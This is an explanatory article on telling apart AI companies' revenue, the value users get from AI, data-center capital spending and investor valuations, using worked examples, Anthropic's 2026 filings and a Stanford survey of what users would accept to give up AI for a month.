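# AI revenue, economic value, capital spending and valuations: how to tell them apart and check one against another

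## What users gain, what companies earn and what investors pay

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sell access to them, usually by monthly subscription or by the amount of use. Customers pay because the systems save them time or do something they want done. Other companies build and equip the data centers the systems run on, and investors buy shares in both. People who argue over whether AI is "worth it" may therefore mean any of four quantities: the money AI companies earn, the benefit people and firms get from AI, the amount companies spend on data centers, or the prices investors pay for shares.

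These quantities differ greatly in size, and each can change without the others. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took in $11.6 billion from customers in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in November (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets that year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

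Anyone judging a claim such as "AI is a bubble" has to know how large each quantity is, how a change in one affects the others, and when a gap between two of them is a warning. A bubble is a period in which asset prices rise far above what later earnings justify, and then fall. Nobody can confirm a bubble while prices are still rising, because the later earnings aren't known yet, but analysts can calculate how much earnings would have to grow to justify the prices.

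### One customer and one seller

In an invented example, a firm pays $200 a month for an AI assistant that saves it $1,000 a month in labor. The seller is an AI developer, a company that builds and sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer spends $120 a month on the computing this customer uses.

Revenue is what customers pay a company over a period, before subtracting costs. Productivity value is the extra output or saved cost that firms get from using AI. Here, revenue is $200 a month and productivity value is $1,000, so the firm is $800 better off. Economists call this kind of gain, the worth of a good to its users beyond what they pay for it, consumer surplus, though the name suits households better than firms. A firm's $800 appears in its own profit, or in lower prices for its customers if competitors buy the same assistant and pass on the saving.

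The seller also gains producer surplus, which is the price it receives minus its marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more customer. In the example, producer surplus is $80, or 40% of the price, and business people would usually call it the margin on the sale. The two gains add up to $880, which is the $1,000 of saved labor minus the $120 of computing used.

Now a rival offers an equally good assistant, and the seller has to cut its price to $130 to keep the customer. (Competition is one reason why AI prices fall; cheaper computing is another.)

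| Per month | Price of $200 | Price of $130 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor saved (productivity value) | $1,000 | $1,000 | none |
| Seller's revenue | $200 | $130 | −$70 (−35%) |
| Seller's computing cost | $120 | $120 | none |
| Buyer's gain | $800 | $870 | +$70 |
| Seller's margin | $80 | $10 | −$70 |
| Buyer's gain plus seller's margin | $880 | $880 | none |

The assistant does the same work as before. Revenue has fallen by 35% and the margin by seven-eighths, and the buyer has gained every dollar that the seller lost. Someone who saw only the revenue figures might conclude that AI had become less useful. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the seller had no rivals and raised the price to $300, revenue would rise by half, but the buyer would save no more labor than before.

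In a real market a lower price also brings in new buyers, and then the total value does change. Macmillan's *Consumer and Producer Surplus* gives the example of a campus bookstore that sells used textbooks at $30. Three students, who would have paid up to $59, $45 and $35, buy one each and gain $49 between them. A fourth, who would pay at most $25, goes without. If the store cut its price to $20, the fourth student would buy as well and the students' combined gain would rise to $84, while the store's revenue would fall from $90 to $80. With enough new buyers, revenue would rise instead. A price cut therefore reveals little about a whole industry's revenue unless the number of buyers is also known.

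People may gain a good deal from a free chatbot, but none of that gain appears in any company's sales because they pay nothing for it. Economists have to estimate it in other ways, such as by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving the chatbot up.

### Margin and profit

Profit is what remains of revenue after all costs, including fixed costs, which stay the same however many customers there are. An AI developer's fixed costs are large because it must pay researchers and train new models before it can sell anything. Suppose the seller has 1,000 customers like the one above. At $200 a month, its yearly revenue is $2.4 million, serving the customers costs $1.44 million in computing, and the margin is $960,000. If staff and research cost another $600,000, the profit is $360,000. At $130 a month, the margin shrinks to $120,000 and the seller loses $480,000, although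 each customer still pays $10 a month more than their computing costs.

An AI company can therefore make money on each query and still lose money overall. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development rather than serving customers. Whether a company made a profit can also depend on the measure. Tully explains that, for the same half-year, Anthropic reported an enormous loss under standard accounting rules and a modest operating profit on its own adjusted measure. Most of the loss came from a change in the estimated value of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, and did not involve any cash leaving the company.

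### The chain of payments

The $120 that the seller spends on computing is another company's revenue. Most AI developers rent their computing from clouds, companies that run data centers and sell the use of them. The largest clouds belong to hyperscalers, the few very large companies that build and run most cloud data centers. These are chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, though Meta builds mainly for its own use. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Clouds buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, which pay foundries, above all TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Sometimes an application company sells users a product built on a developer's model and pays the developer for each use.

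Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply, and cloud companies do most of it in this chain. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, points out that running AI takes a growing physical stock of data centers, power equipment, cooling systems, networks and specialized chips, although people tend to discuss AI as something intangible.

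Suppose the cloud in the example spends $4 million on chips to serve the seller's 1,000 customers, expects the chips to last five years, and pays $300,000 a year for power and staff. In the first year it receives $1.44 million from the seller and pays out $4.3 million, so its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) is negative $2.86 million. Its accounts still show a profit of $340,000, because only one-fifth of the chips' cost, $800,000, counts against the first year. This charge is called depreciation, and it spreads an asset's cost over its useful life.

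Over five years the cloud collects $5.7 million after running costs, having paid $4 million for the chips, so the investment makes money. If better chips made the old ones worthless after three years, it would have collected only $3.42 million and lost money. The first year's reported profit would then have been too high, because it was calculated using a guess about how long the chips would last.

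The chipmaker, by contrast, records the whole $4 million as revenue on delivery. Newton (2026) explains in *Follow the Money* that in a boom, the industry's total reported profit rises while spending grows, because suppliers book the spending as revenue at once, at high margins, and the clouds spread the expense over five years or more. The effect reverses when spending slows. If the cloud in the example buys no chips in the second year, the chipmaker's sales to it drop to zero, but the cloud still records $800,000 of depreciation.

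Adding up revenue along the chain also counts the same money more than once. In the first year the seller, the cloud and the chipmaker report $7.84 million between them, but users paid only $2.4 million. Newton separates money that comes from outside the AI economy from money that passes between AI companies. Users' payments, investors' capital and the profits that hyperscalers make in older businesses such as advertising all come from outside, but only users' payments are evidence that anybody wants the product.

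Developers may spend very little on capital goods. Tully describes how Anthropic has leased capacity from companies such as Microsoft, which pay for the chips and install them. Anthropic is now starting to buy some chips itself, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that it also plans to set up its own data centers. Leasing still carries risk. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity in future years, and the buyer often cannot cancel it. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), the capacity Anthropic has contracted sits on other companies' balance sheets, and those companies can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay. A developer with small capital spending and large commitments is as exposed to a fall in demand as one that owns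 its machines, and so are the companies that lease capacity to it.

### Flows and stocks

Economists distinguish flows, which they measure over a period, from stocks, which they measure at a single date. Revenue, profit, consumer surplus, productivity value, capital spending and depreciation are all flows, and a figure for any of them means little without the period it covers, such as a month, a quarter or a year. Installed capital, meaning all the chips and buildings a company owns on a given day, is a stock. Capital spending adds to it, and wear and obsolescence reduce it.

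A valuation, the total price investors put on a company, is also a stock. It reflects the profits that investors expect over all future years, with distant years counting for less. Suppose investors value the seller of the assistant at $20 million. That is about eight times its current yearly revenue of $2.4 million and 56 times its current yearly profit, so they must expect profit to grow a great deal. The $17.6 million difference between the valuation and yearly revenue does not measure overpayment, because the valuation reflects all future years and the revenue covers only one.

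A valuation depends on expectations, so it can change overnight. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation rose by about a third between the evening its share price was set and the first morning of trading, although its customers had not paid it any more. A valuation can also fall while revenue grows. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that its parent, Alphabet, then had the worst trading day in its history. Total earnings had missed forecasts, and investors worried that AI was taking business away from search. Alphabet's share price covers search as well as AI, so its valuation is a poor measure of what investors think AI is worth.

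Many public arguments compare a stock with a flow, or treat several years of spending as a yearly cost. Peck's *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (September 2026) describes an analysis by the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, who found that hyperscalers' spending since 2024 was far ahead of their AI revenue over the same years. That gap alone doesn't show that the spending will lose money. By the same calculation, the invented cloud has a shortfall of $2.56 million at the end of its first year, and its chips go on to pay for themselves. The calculation leaves out the revenue that existing equipment will earn later. It also leaves out the cost of power and staff, which makes the position look better than it is.

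Bernstein and Cummings argue that much of the money went on chips that lose their value after about five years, so the revenue has to arrive soon, and they estimate how fast it would have to grow. This is a better comparison than the subtraction alone because it turns the outlay into required revenue, the yearly sales needed to cover running costs, repay the outlay and earn a normal return. Cummings still expects AI to yield very large profits eventually, but later than the present spending requires.

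### When a gap is a warning

A gap between what users gain and what sellers earn is normal. Buyers of most goods would have paid more than they did, and the firm in the example gains four times what it pays. The gap is a problem only for investors who bought shares expecting sellers to keep more of the value.

A gap between capital spending and cash coming in is also normal while a company is building, but the company must find the money elsewhere. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that capital spending at America's largest technology firms exceeded their operating earnings in the third quarter of 2025, which had not happened before. Companies in that position draw down savings, borrow or sell shares, and can continue only as long as lenders and shareholders are willing. The danger grows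 when the assets wear out before they bring in enough revenue to cover their cost.

A high valuation beside a small profit is harder to interpret, since fast-growing companies often have one. It becomes a warning when the profits needed to justify the price are implausible. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, judged the risks to the wider economy moderate. But it said the boom's survival depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations, and it described the large gap between share prices and debt-market pricing as a sign of tension, with share prices far ahead.

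All three gaps can widen at once even if the technology works. Suppose the seller of the assistant has committed to renting the cloud provider's chips for five years, and then the rival appears and the assistant's price drops to $130. The assistant's customers are $840,000 a year better off than before. The seller is losing $480,000 a year and still owes its rent, so the cloud provider has to consider whether the seller can pay. The investors who valued the seller at $20 million have bought a company with no profit.

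## Counting the revenue of AI companies

Figures available in November 2026 for Anthropic's yearly revenue included $4.6 billion, $35 billion, $68 billion and $81 billion. All four were correct, but they covered different periods, and the largest was about a month's sales scaled up to a full year. Totals for the whole industry differ even more, because compilers also include different companies and count different kinds of payment.

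To get a sound revenue figure, an analyst has to decide which layer of the chain to include and count each payment only once. The analyst also has to check which period the figure covers, whether it has been audited, and whether it includes sales through partners at full price or after the partner's cut.

### Layers and double counting

Adding AI companies' revenue to their cloud providers' revenue can count a lot of money twice. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it $11.6 billion, and Tully puts its computing costs at $5.6 billion. Most of that was rent paid to cloud providers, which also reported it as revenue. Adding Anthropic's revenue to the cloud providers' revenue from Anthropic gives up to $17.2 billion, about 50% more than the customers paid.

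SpaceX builds AI models and also rents out supercomputers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029, or $3.75 billion a quarter. That equals 22% of what Anthropic's customers paid in the third quarter of 2026, and an analyst who adds the two companies' AI revenue counts that money twice.

The simplest way to avoid counting the same money twice is to count revenue in only one layer of the supply chain. Developers' revenue shows how much customers pay for models, while the revenue of clouds and chipmakers shows how much computing the industry is renting and building. To measure the whole chain, an analyst can instead add up each company's value added (its revenue minus what it pays suppliers), as statisticians do to calculate gross domestic product. On that basis, Anthropic contributed about $6.0 billion in the second quarter, and its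 suppliers and their suppliers contributed the other $5.6 billion, for a total of $11.6 billion, which equals Anthropic's revenue.

Application companies raise the same problem at the other end of the chain. If a firm sells a coding tool for $50 a month and pays a model developer $30 of that, users have paid $50. Counting only developers' revenue gives $30, and adding both companies' revenue gives $80. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Any of them that resell its models inside their own products report some of that money again.

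### Run-rate and reported revenue

Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, and there is no standard formula for it. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, then adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Its run-rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from roughly $71 billion a month earlier. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so a busy month raises the figure a lot. If customers spent an extra $500 million on a one-off project in those 28 days, the run-rate would rise by $6.5 billion.

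| Measure | Anthropic's yearly revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | about $4.6 billion | annual accounts |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | about $35 billion | mostly unaudited quarterly accounts |
| Third quarter of 2026 times four | about $68 billion | one unaudited quarter |
| Run-rate at October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | the company's own formula |

The $35 billion is the sum of four quarters: about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, then $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. It is the best measure of Anthropic's revenue over the past year.

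A run-rate doesn't always exaggerate revenue, though. In *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, 董, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, notes that Anthropic's published run-rate at the end of 2025 was above $9 billion, about twice its revenue that year. But in the first nine months of 2026 its revenue was $33.2 billion, more than three times that run-rate. The $65 billion run-rate it announced in July implied about $16.3 billion a quarter, and its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. When a company is growing fast, its run-rate is higher than its revenue over the past year and lower than its revenue over the next. The reverse is true when sales fall.

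Reported revenue, by contrast, follows GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, though not all of it is audited. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, and include audited accounts for past full years. Anthropic's interim statements for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The SEC doesn't vouch for the numbers either, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carries the standard notice to that effect. Anthropic is still legally answerable for what it files, which makes these figures much firmer than a run-rate or a leak.

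Some of the revenue may not last, whichever measure an analyst uses. Nolan reported Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. Applying that range to revenue from the first nine months gives $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### Gross and net booking

Many customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company's marketplace. Suppose a customer pays $100 there, and the cloud company keeps $16 and passes on $84. Under gross booking, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $16 of expense. Under net booking, it would record $84 of revenue. Profit is the same either way, but gross booking makes Anthropic look larger and lowers its profit margin.

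Anthropic reports revenue gross, before subtracting the share its cloud partners keep. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' account of a draft prospectus, $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47%, went through Amazon and Google, which kept about $351 million. Subtracting that share would have reduced the year's revenue by 8%, from about $4.6 billion to about $4.2 billion. If the same proportions held in October 2026, Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate would be about $75 billion net.

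How the accounting rules apply depends on which company is the "principal", meaning the one that sells the service to the customer, and which is only an agent. Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. According to 龙, OpenAI told its investors and staff that this treatment inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That can't be right for 2025, when the fees came to about a third of a billion dollars, but it is plausible for the run-rate. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) put Anthropic's run-rate at $47 billion in late May. If the fees were the same proportion of revenue as in 2025, they would come to about $3.5 billion a year.

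OpenAI reports net revenue, counting only its share of what partners such as Microsoft sell. The gap between the two methods could be much wider for OpenAI. If a cloud provider runs the model on its own machines, sells $100 of use and pays the developer $20, gross revenue is five times net revenue. Converting OpenAI's figures to Anthropic's method requires the terms of OpenAI's contracts, and 董 reported that investors who tried it concluded they didn't have enough information. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers either method acceptable if a company applies it consistently.

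### Anthropic's income statement

The quarterly accounts show that the business grew very fast and moved back and forth between operating profit and loss. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and gains or losses on financial instruments.

| $ billions, 2026 | January to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Operating income | −0.7 | −0.6 |
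| Adjusted operating income | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Net income | −80.7 | −23.3 |
| Loss from revaluing convertible notes (in the third quarter, also similar instruments) | 72.4 | 21.9 |

Anthropic's half-year results combine an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter with an operating profit of $974 million in the second, its first according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Revenue had more than doubled in three months. Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, and the company returned to a loss of $567 million.

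Rijo attributes that loss mainly to two items. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than its multi-year ones, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. If long-term contracts had supplied the same computing at two-thirds of the price, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion that quarter. Anthropic has signed some $900 billion of long-term commitments partly to get cheaper capacity, but those commitments are also risky.

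Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts also reduced the increase in Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Adjusted operating income excludes share-based pay and the non-cash charitable charges. These came to about $3.0 billion in the third quarter, of which the donation program accounted for $2.0 billion, leaving roughly $1.0 billion for share-based pay. Share-based pay is a cost to shareholders because it reduces their ownership of the company, though companies argue that it uses no cash. Adjusted profit is therefore best read next to the GAAP figure.

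Cash flow is a third measure. In the first half of the year, Anthropic collected $3.93 billion more from its operations than it paid out. After $482 million of capital spending, its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion, by Tully's calculation. A company can have an operating loss and a positive cash flow in the same period when many of its expenses are non-cash, or when customers pay early and it pays suppliers late. Interest also adds to cash flow, and Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

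### How a higher valuation produces a loss

Most of the $80.7 billion loss came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares, usually on terms fixed in advance. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and may convert the loan into 10 million shares, at $10 a share. If the share price rises to $40, those shares are then worth $400 million. If the company carries the note at its current market value, it must raise the debt on its books from $100 million to $400 million and record the $300 million increase as a loss.

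No cash has changed hands, and when the investor converts, the debt disappears and the company issues 10 million new shares. The older shareholders bear a cost, because the company has sold shares at $10 that are now worth $40, but that cost is separate from whether customers pay enough to cover the company's expenses. Under the same rule, if the share price fell from $40 to $20, the company would report a $200 million gain in a year when investors had lost confidence in it.

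Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's first-half loss to its notes, whose value had to rise with the stock's. In practice, he says, holders had already converted them. The rise in the stock's value also made Amazon look more profitable. Ehsan reported that Amazon's second-quarter net income included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Neither the loss nor the gain belongs in a count of AI revenue or in a judgment about whether selling AI is profitable.

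### Whether training is a running cost

An AI developer uses computing both to run finished models for customers and to train new ones. American accounting rules generally require companies to record research and development as an expense when they spend the money, so Anthropic's $5.6 billion of computing spending in the second quarter covers both uses. Downing's report on the prospectus showed that research accounted for the larger share of computing spending in the first half of the year.

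If research took 60% of the second-quarter computing bill, serving customers would have cost $2.2 billion in computing against $11.6 billion of revenue, a margin of about 80% before staff and other costs. On that assumption, the business is already very profitable and is spending its profits on growth, provided training is treated as an investment, like building a factory. If training is instead a running cost, the relevant figure is the $974 million of operating income, or the third-quarter loss.

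Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model in its first year. In the second year, the model brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to run, while the developer spends $2.5 billion training a successor. The developer's accounts show a loss of $500 million for the second year, but the first model, counted as a separate project, made a profit of $1 billion. If the successor also brings in only $3 billion and costs $1 billion to run, it loses $500 million on the same basis. Treating training as an investment therefore makes the present look better only if each new, more expensive model earns correspondingly more.

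How long a model keeps earning also matters. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that models released in the six months to the end of September earned over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If a model needs replacing twice a year, the cost of training it is close to a running cost. The 80% figure somewhat overstates Anthropic's dependence on new models, since many customers who switched would have kept using the old ones if the new ones hadn't been available. Yet rivals release better models every few months, and a developer that stopped training would probably report excellent profits for a few quarters and then lose its customers.

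In 2026, Anthropic was making money on its existing models, but by the ordinary accounting measure it was roughly breaking even once the cost of developing their replacements was included. The break-even result is the better guide for an investor as long as rivals keep training new models. The profit on existing models is more reassuring for a customer who worries that the service will vanish, because a developer short of money could cut research and keep running the models it has.

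### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures come from press reports. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put its run-rate at $50 billion in early October. 董, citing Bloomberg, adds that OpenAI expected its run-rate to reach about $70 billion by the end of the year and its revenue for all of 2026 to be about $35 billion. Technology shares fell on the day of the correction, partly because investors tried to restate OpenAI's figure on Anthropic's basis and got a lower one than they had hoped for.

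*Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, which puts OpenAI's below $11.6 billion for the quarter. But OpenAI reports net revenue and Anthropic reports gross revenue, so customers may have spent more on OpenAI's models than the comparison suggests. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentioned reports that OpenAI had put off its own share sale until 2027, so the public may have to wait for audited figures.

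SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and the $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic comes from its own filing, so the figure is more reliable than any available for OpenAI. However, it is a contract price for the use of computers. At $15 billion a year, it would make SpaceX a substantial cloud business, but it doesn't show that people are buying SpaceX's own models, which compete with Anthropic's. Any figure for SpaceX's "AI revenue" should therefore separate computer rental from model sales.

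### AI revenue inside the hyperscalers

Hyperscalers' accounts mix AI revenue with revenue from other business. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had revenue of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, according to Ehsan. The increase of about $12.9 billion included rent from AI developers, spending by firms running AI models for their own purposes, and spending on ordinary computing unrelated to AI. Amazon doesn't disclose how much Anthropic paid. Ehsan also points out that Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and get some of the money back as cloud spending, so it is hard to tell how much of that demand would exist without the investment.

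Bundles also make AI revenue ambiguous. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 office subscription and raises the price to $36, it could count either the extra $6 or the whole $36 as AI revenue. The lower figure is more defensible, but the company chooses which one to announce.

AI revenue is even harder to count in advertising. Meta and Google use AI to decide which ads to show to whom, but advertisers pay only for the ads. Suppose a company's advertising revenue rises from $100 billion to $120 billion in a year when it also gained users, raised prices and installed a better model. To isolate the model's effect, the company can keep a random 5% of users on the old system and compare revenue per user between the two groups. If revenue per user is 6% lower on the old system, the new model adds roughly $7 billion a year in revenue. This measures only the improvement over the previous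 system, which also used machine learning. A comparison with a system that used no machine learning would give a far larger number.

The $7 billion is real money that the company gained by using AI in its own business, so it resembles the $1,000 of labor that the customer saved in the AI assistant example more than the $200 that the seller received. It should be listed separately from sales of AI, minus any revenue the company loses if chatbots draw users away from its other products.

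### Totals for the industry

Estimates of AI revenue in 2025 ran from $14.2 billion for consumer subscriptions worldwide to perhaps $100 billion for all US AI services. Neither estimate includes all of the other, because the low one leaves out businesses that pay by usage and the high one leaves out other countries.

The two definitions can give very different figures for Anthropic. Its draft prospectus, as described in 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026), divided 2025 revenue into about $3.8 billion from usage and $789 million from subscriptions, with nearly two-thirds of sales in the United States. A worldwide count of subscriptions would therefore include at most $789 million from Anthropic, while a count of everything it sold in the United States would include about $3 billion, nearly four times as much. A wide definition of "AI services" may also include the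 computing that developers rent, which raises the total further through double counting.

The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is a floor for AI companies' total revenue in 2026. Brookhart and colleagues put the two companies' combined run-rate at about $100 billion in July. By autumn it was about $131 billion ($81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI), ignoring the difference between gross and net revenue. Revenue for the calendar year will be much lower. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion through September and would reach $50 billion to $54 billion for the year if the last quarter matched the third quarter or October's pace. With OpenAI's expected $35 billion, the total would be $85 billion to $89 billion.

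That sum leaves out Google's and Microsoft's sales of AI, the Chinese developers, and the markup application companies charge on the models they resell. It does include those application companies' payments for the models, so adding their full revenue would count the payments twice. An analyst comparing revenue with the cost of the data centers should use the calendar-year figure against a calendar year's costs, and use the $131 billion for questions about the year ahead.

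## Estimating what consumers gain from AI

Revenue figures leave out most chatbot users, because they don't pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026 and found that three in four had no paid subscription, either their own or through an employer.

### Why free services barely register

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians measure that value using prices, so a free service adds nothing to GDP. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a letter in ten minutes instead of an hour, GDP does not include the 50 minutes saved, as Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) explained in *AI’s Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*.

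Free AI can reduce GDP while making people better off. Suppose a family replaces a $200-a-month tutor with a free chatbot that does the job as well. The family saves $200 a month, and the tutor loses the same amount in sales. HSBC's July 2026 research note *The billions of AI consumer surplus* suggests that households may spend such savings on clothing, entertainment and eating out, which would bring GDP back up. But it also points out that much AI use replaces things that were already free, such as web searches, and so saves time rather than money.

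GDP includes what buyers spend on AI computing, which the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate at about $250 billion a year, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). It leaves out users' gain beyond what anyone pays. DeLong (2026), in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, expects this large unmeasured gain to be the main effect of AI, alongside huge capital spending and tiny gains in measured GDP.

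One proposed remedy is GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds the gains from new and free goods to the usual statistics. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues describe the method in *GDP-B* (2025). In an earlier version (2023), they estimated that counting Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63 points.

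To do this, economists need a value for each free good. With an ordinary good, they can observe how many buyers drop out as the price rises, but they can't do this when the price stays at zero. Brynjolfsson, Kim and Oh (2023), in *The Attention Economy*, put a value on the time people spend on free internet services. The more common method now is a choice experiment of the kind that Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) described in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. Researchers offer people money to go without the good, vary the amount, and record how many accept.

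A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which they would give up a good. It equals consumer surplus for a free service, and also for a paid one, because a person who gives up the service also stops paying for it. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot worth $60 a month to them should accept $40 a month to give it up.

### How the Stanford survey works

Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They used quotas to match the sample to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and excluded anyone who had never used generative AI. They surveyed 1,500 people in July 2025 and kept 1,491 responses, then surveyed 2,000 in March 2026 and kept 1,908. To catch careless or dishonest answers, they listed an invented AI product among the real ones, and nobody claimed to have used it.

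Each person had to say whether they would give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. A computer showed each person one sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and the person answered yes or no. People find this easier than naming a price, but a single answer shows only whether that person's price is above or below the offer, so the researchers had to combine everyone's answers.

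They did so with a logit curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. The probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

where α sets how readily people accept in general and β how quickly acceptance rises with the logarithm of the offer. The median is the offer that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β). In March 2026 it was $11.48. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, from $0 up to the highest offer of $500, and it was $124.50.

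That area equals the average of users' prices. If three users have prices of $5, $50 and $300, all three refuse any offer below $5, two-thirds refuse offers between $5 and $50, and one-third refuse offers between $50 and $300. The area is 5 + 45 × 2/3 + 250 × 1/3, or about $118, which is also the average of the three prices.

The published mean and median are enough to work out the rest of the curve. They imply an α of about −1.0 and a β of about 0.41, and these shares:

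| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would refuse, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

More than a quarter of users would accept $1 to give up AI for a month, while a sizeable minority would refuse $500.

### From one user to the whole country

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated a national total by multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve months. A separate survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 56% of American adults used generative AI in late 2025. Applying that share to the 206 million people aged 18 to 64 gives 115.3 million users. The total excludes people over 64, although the choice experiment had no upper age limit.

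| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Mean × users × 12 | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |

The 48% increase in the total is probably too high, because the user counts are older than the surveys. The July 2025 total uses a 48% adoption rate from early that year, but adoption had reached 55% by August. With that figure, the July total would have been about $133 billion and the increase to March 2026 about 29%, nearly all of it from higher valuations. The March total may be slightly low, because its adoption rate dates from the previous November.

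Stanford Digital Economy Lab's regularly updated web page *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year before. It splits each change into three parts. Between July 2025 and March 2026, by the published figures, higher valuations at the old number of users added $31.4 billion, more users at the old valuation added $19.5 billion, and the combined effect of the two added $5.3 billion. Over the next four months the total rose by only $11 billion and the average valuation fell slightly, so growth in the number of users accounts for more than the whole increase, and there must have been over 122 million users in July.

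Before the July survey, the blogger stevenc81 wrote in *What AI is actually worth* that a flat or falling average would suggest that the earlier growth was partly due to novelty. That is possible, but the average would also fall if newer users valued AI less than early users did. A small drop between two surveys of this size could also be due to chance.

The $67 billion increase over the year is about 0.2% of American GDP. By a rough calculation, counting it under GDP-B would have added 0.2 percentage points to measured growth, at least twice the estimated effect of Facebook.

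### The typical user and the total

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two medians for 2025, $3.39 in their results table and $2.27 in the text. The table's figure is more reliable because it matches the abstract. By that figure, the median rose a little over threefold by March 2026, rather than the fivefold implied by the text. A smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents.

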